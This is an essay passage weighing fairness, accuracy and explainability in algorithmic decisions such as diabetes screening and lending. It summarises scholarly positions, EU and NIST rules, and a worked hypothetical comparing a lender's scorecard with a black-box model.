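One approach is to choose the system with the best consequences for people and to treat fairness measures only as rough guides. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, using diabetes screening as an example. A test takes the patient's time and money, so it is worthwhile only if her risk of diabetes is above about 1.5%. They used survey data on 18,000 Americans to estimate risk from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity.

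The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. It estimated a risk of 1.15% for a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient, too low to warrant a test, although the true rate for such patients was close to 2%. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a worthwhile test, and about 9% of white patients would have had one that was not worthwhile.

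Equalising error rates also did harm. With race included and a single 1.5% cut-off, doctors would fail to test 1.7% of white patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients among those with diabetes. Cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%, but only by testing white patients who don't need it and turning away Asian patients who do. The best argument for judging by consequences is that a fairness rule can hurt people in every group, including the one it was meant to protect.

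In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) considered a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They proved that following one of several common fairness definitions will almost always give the college less of both than it could get by pursuing those two aims directly. For lending, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recommended in an earlier version of the paper that lenders estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as possible and usually apply one cut-off to everyone. They allowed different standards for different groups where these would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

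Diabetes screening is an easy case because testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court, where Black residents live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produces 710 extra appearances. When the researchers described a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19% chose the plan that kept the most people out of jail. The most popular plan matched Black residents' share of the city's population, and many people wanted to give them more than half.

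The main objection to adding up benefits is that it can ignore what is owed to each person. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that someone could reasonably oppose the use of race in medicine on principle, or because it encourages belief in inborn racial differences. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), which also favours judging by consequences, concedes that in practice it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out which outcomes people prefer. For example, a lender may know who repaid, but not which loans paid for a training course and which only delayed a bankruptcy.

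### Treating an explanation as a right

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation of important decisions about them. One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

In *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022), she bases the right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes. This matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, employers and lenders. For the interest to support a right, three things must be true:

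1. The interest is important, widely shared and under threat.
2. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives would.
3. The cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement.

Vredenburgh argues that audits are not enough, citing the case of Kyle Behm, who was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people have no lawyer in the family and would not know they could challenge such a score. They need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant.

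To satisfy this right, Vredenburgh asks for a general description of the rules, the reasons for them, and free expert help in using this information. A lender would not have to publish its code. When an Australian system wrongly identified welfare recipients as owing money, campaigners publicised its basic method, which spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. People with seasonal work could then see the mistake and contest their debts.

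She also lets organisations use complex models and explain them with simpler rules, but says that false explanations are useless or harmful. This restriction is serious because the simpler rules can describe a model less faithfully for some groups than for others. She would forbid a system that gives people no chance to understand how to comply with its rules if its decisions impose serious harm or withhold something people are entitled to. She treats credit as an entitlement and notes that US law already requires lenders to give the main reasons for every refusal.

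Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue against a general right to an explanation on the grounds that cases in which only an explanation would protect something important are too rare to support one. Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, also reject a general right. They argue that demanding explanations people can check makes open-ended decisions worse, where the criteria have to be discovered along the way. They think organisations still sometimes owe a full explanation for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

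Their objection applies more strongly to hiring a chief executive than to making an ordinary loan, where the lender can state its criteria in advance. A lender may also have a duty to give each applicant's case proper consideration, which Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* can be breached by using an opaque system.

### Putting reliability first

The bioethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy before explanation where doctors don't understand the underlying causes. Doctors have often used treatments that worked without knowing why, and a less accurate model means more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. People are also poor at explaining their own decisions, so it seems unreasonable to require better explanations from a machine. Others who share his view add that hospitals can check a model for discrimination by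 comparing its results between groups, without understanding how it works.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies that patients are affected by the final decision, which usually involves a person as well as a model. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the two disagreed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate model than with a 75% accurate one, and they put in less effort with the better model.

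These results show that a model's accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation methods have helped little or not at all in experiments. He has more hope for explanations designed for a particular task, which made people's decisions more accurate in a few studies. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, people who care only about outcomes have no reason to reject it.

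His other argument is that mistakes are hard to challenge when nobody can explain the decision. A refused loan applicant may agree with every fact in her file and still think the lender drew the wrong conclusion, but she can't argue against its reasoning if nobody knows what it was.

To the charge that demanding explanations from AI sets a double standard, Buijsman replies that people's explanations, however imperfect, give others something to judge. Vredenburgh avoids the charge because she demands explanations from human bureaucracies too. Karlan and Kugelberg still think that supporters of a right to an explanation ask more of some automated decisions than of similar policy decisions. A fair comparison would apply the same tests to the model and to the people it would replace, as Amsterdam did when it measured its caseworkers' errors.

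Buijsman suggests a compromise in which a person must be able to explain the decision without referring to the model's output. For example, a loan officer could use an opaque model to find missing documents or unusual entries, and then decide for reasons she can state. This would reduce the savings from automation.

### Changing the options

Some researchers object to the question itself. The policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that fairness measures appear to force a choice because they examine a decision in isolation. He recommends also asking why the groups differ and whether the decision has to do so much harm. The philosopher Sina Fazelpour and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in 2020 that reducing a gap in a fairness measure is a poor goal unless we know how the injustice arose and who is responsible for correcting it.

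The rides to court illustrate their point. The city has to choose between 730 and 710 appearances only because it has $10,000, one courthouse and a practice of jailing people who miss a hearing. Holding some hearings by video might help more people in both groups than any way of dividing the rides. Vredenburgh similarly suggests, in discussing explanations, that if people desperately need advice on how to qualify for something scarce, it may be better to make that thing less scarce.

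The main reply is that somebody still has to decide how to divide this month's rides. Similarly, a lender can improve its records and stop using a misleading prediction target, but it can't end housing segregation before answering today's applicants. Looking for better options is a good first step, but the lender still needs a way to choose among those it has now.

### Can better statistics settle the matter?

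In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that technical choices can sometimes resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability without any moral judgement. They define a trade-off as a choice between two goals that cannot both be met, where neither option is clearly better overall. A trade-off can therefore be escaped by finding a way to meet both goals or by showing that one option is clearly better overall.

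The first way to resolve a conflict is to find a model that meets both goals. Grote and Buchholz use Cynthia Rudin's example of a three-rule model that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. They also mention neural networks that read mammograms by comparing parts of an image with typical examples, as a doctor might. The second way is to show that one goal clearly matters more for the task. Biologists use AlphaFold to predict the structure of proteins and can test its predictions in the laboratory, so for now they have good reason to put accuracy ahead of being able to follow how the model works.

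Fabian Beigang argued in 2023 that equalised odds and predictive parity, which ordinarily conflict when base rates differ, become compatible if researchers redefine them using causal methods. The impossibility theorem still applies to the original measures, and a defendant who complains about the original false positive rate may not accept the new definition as an answer.

Grote and Buchholz are right that some supposed moral dilemmas are only the result of poor engineering. But their second solution works only if people agree on what the system is for. Biologists agree about the purpose of AlphaFold, while a lender's managers, applicants and regulators may disagree about whether a credit model should maximise profit, widen access to credit or prevent unaffordable debt. Statistics can show how well each model would serve each aim, but choosing the aim is still a moral or political decision.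 Grote and Buchholz also accept that some conflicts may have no technical solution, and their analysis does not cover large language models.

### Is transparency valuable in itself?

How much accuracy someone should give up for transparency depends on why transparency matters. Grote and Buchholz treat interpretability as a means to other things, such as finding bias or justifying an output. On that view, a lender may use a black-box model if audits find bias as well as interpretability would, and it should not give up any accuracy for explanations that nobody can use.

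Vredenburgh also sees explanations as a means, but to people's ability to act on their own behalf rather than to better results. A more accurate model does not replace that ability, though a free adviser who can find out why an application failed and help correct it might.

According to Buijsman, the philosopher Seth Lazar holds that people who have power over others must exercise it through legitimate procedures, and that explanations are part of what makes it legitimate. On this view, even a system with ideal results would be unacceptable if the people subject to it could not hold anyone to account, so accuracy cannot make up for a lack of accountability. The argument is more convincing for a welfare office than for one small lender among many.

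One way to test whether people value transparency for more than its effect on results is to ask whether they would still object to secrecy if it led to exactly the same decisions. Many people seem to value trials for more than their results, since defendants expect a hearing even if the verdict is obvious.

### What public rules require

In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's expert group asks organisations to identify conflicts between its requirements and weigh them by the risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. If no ethically acceptable compromise exists, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. The people who choose a compromise must document their reasons, answer for the choice and keep it under review.

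The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and places several duties on their developers:

- **Data:** examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Developers may use sensitive information such as ethnicity for this purpose, but only under strict conditions.
- **Transparency:** make the system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly.
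- **Accuracy:** achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions.

The act doesn't specify how much accuracy a developer may give up for fairness or transparency, but the developer must record any trade-offs made in meeting these requirements in the technical documentation. A lender that uses such a system must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. People harmed by a significant decision can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

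These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so a lender's present obligations depend on the outcome of that proposal. The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people rights to information about automated decisions and to human intervention, according to an explainer from Tech Policy Press. *An Uninterpretable Right* criticizes legal rights to an explanation as reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are so different.

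NIST's framework asks organisations to decide how much risk they will accept and to settle conflicts openly and with reasons.

| | Binding? | Who decides | What they should document |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU expert group** | No | The organisation developing or using the system | The compromise and the reasons for it |
| **EU AI Act** | Yes | Mainly the developer, subject to the legal requirements and regulators' checks | Design choices, trade-offs, data checks and accuracy |
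| **NIST framework** | No | The organisation, with advice from people affected | Remaining risks, and anything it could not measure |

All three leave much of the choice to organisations that may profit from it. Documentation helps only if someone is willing to look for problems. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which people avoided explanations of AI loan assessments that might have shown them they were profiting from discrimination. Financial incentives had almost no effect on whether people avoided explanations that contained arbitrary details instead of demographic ones.

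### A procedure for deciding

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, list ten ways in which goals such as accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability affect one another. They warn developers against letting one principle dominate when goals conflict without weighing the risks and benefits. Their list is a useful reminder of what to check, but some entries are too general. For example, they state that fairness requirements never improve accuracy, but such requirements can improve it when the recorded outcomes are biased.

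Grote and Buchholz propose four steps: define the conflicting goals, identify the values behind each, consider where people will use the system, and look for modelling choices that would reduce the conflict. A lender also needs a way to decide if the conflict remains. Combining their steps with the other proposals gives the following procedure:

1. **Check that the conflict is real.** Test other models, prediction targets and sources of data, and compare them with the present system, including its staff.
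2. **Rule out unacceptable options.** These include anything illegal, and anything that denies applicants what the lender believes it owes them.
3. **Estimate the effects of the rest.** Report errors, costs and successful appeals for each group, with their uncertainty.
4. **Ask the people affected.** Show them the actual options, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did in their survey, before the lender has committed itself to one.
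5. **Record the decision.** Name the person responsible, the rejected options, the reasons, and the results that would lead the lender to reconsider.

The record should also help applicants. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes six types of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, the data used, the steps taken to ensure fairness, those taken to ensure safety and performance, and the system's impact. A lender using a black-box model can provide most of these, but the reasons are difficult to give.

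Making the aims explicit can be politically awkward. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle points out that many policies are compromises between people who want different things, and work partly because nobody has to say which aim comes first. An official can set the criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether the purpose is to save jobs or to get the money back, but someone building a model to do this has to decide.

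Coyle's main example is the algorithm that set British school grades when the pandemic prevented exams. It was designed to stop grades from rising at each school, so it held down the grades of excellent pupils at schools with poor past results. Small classes were exempt, which benefited private schools. The government had not published the aim beforehand, so statisticians could not warn of the consequences. Coyle doubts that openness about aims can resolve conflicts where people distrust the police or the welfare office, and thinks those institutions must first become more trustworthy.

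### Two answers to one lending choice

Suppose a hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants and money for 600 loans, plus a small reserve for successful appeals. It can use a scorecard that applicants can follow or a more accurate black-box model. Some refusals result from errors in applicants' records, and the scorecard makes those errors easier to find.

| | Scorecard | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 480 | 510 |
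| Loans in default | 120 | 90 |
| Extra loans after a successful appeal, all repaid | 15 | 5 |

Someone who judges by consequences would probably choose the black box. Even after appeals, it gives loans to 20 more people who repay, and 30 fewer people default. The main reason to hesitate is that ten people would win their appeals only with the scorecard. If the same error leads every other lender to refuse them, they may lose far more than one loan. It also matters whether most of them belong to an already disadvantaged group.

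Vredenburgh would first ask what the 400 refused applicants can find out. Suppose the lender explains the black box with a short set of rules that matches 90% of its decisions, but only 80% of its refusals. Under those rules, 80 of the refused applicants would have been approved, so they have no usable explanation. They still have a complaint even though other people get extra loans. She would require the lender to explain those refusals in another way or use the scorecard, unless the burden would be intolerable. That burden includes wrongful refusals of good applicants under the scorecard, who would also have a complaint.

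Both positions could support a third option, in which the lender uses the black box and pays for advisers who can rerun an application with corrected records. Applicants might then win as many appeals as they would under the scorecard, while the lender keeps the black box's greater accuracy. The two positions would still conflict if even the advisers could not find out why the model had refused someone. A lender judging by consequences could still use the black box if its results were good enough, but Vredenburgh would not allow that for a decision as serious as credit if a workable alternative existed.
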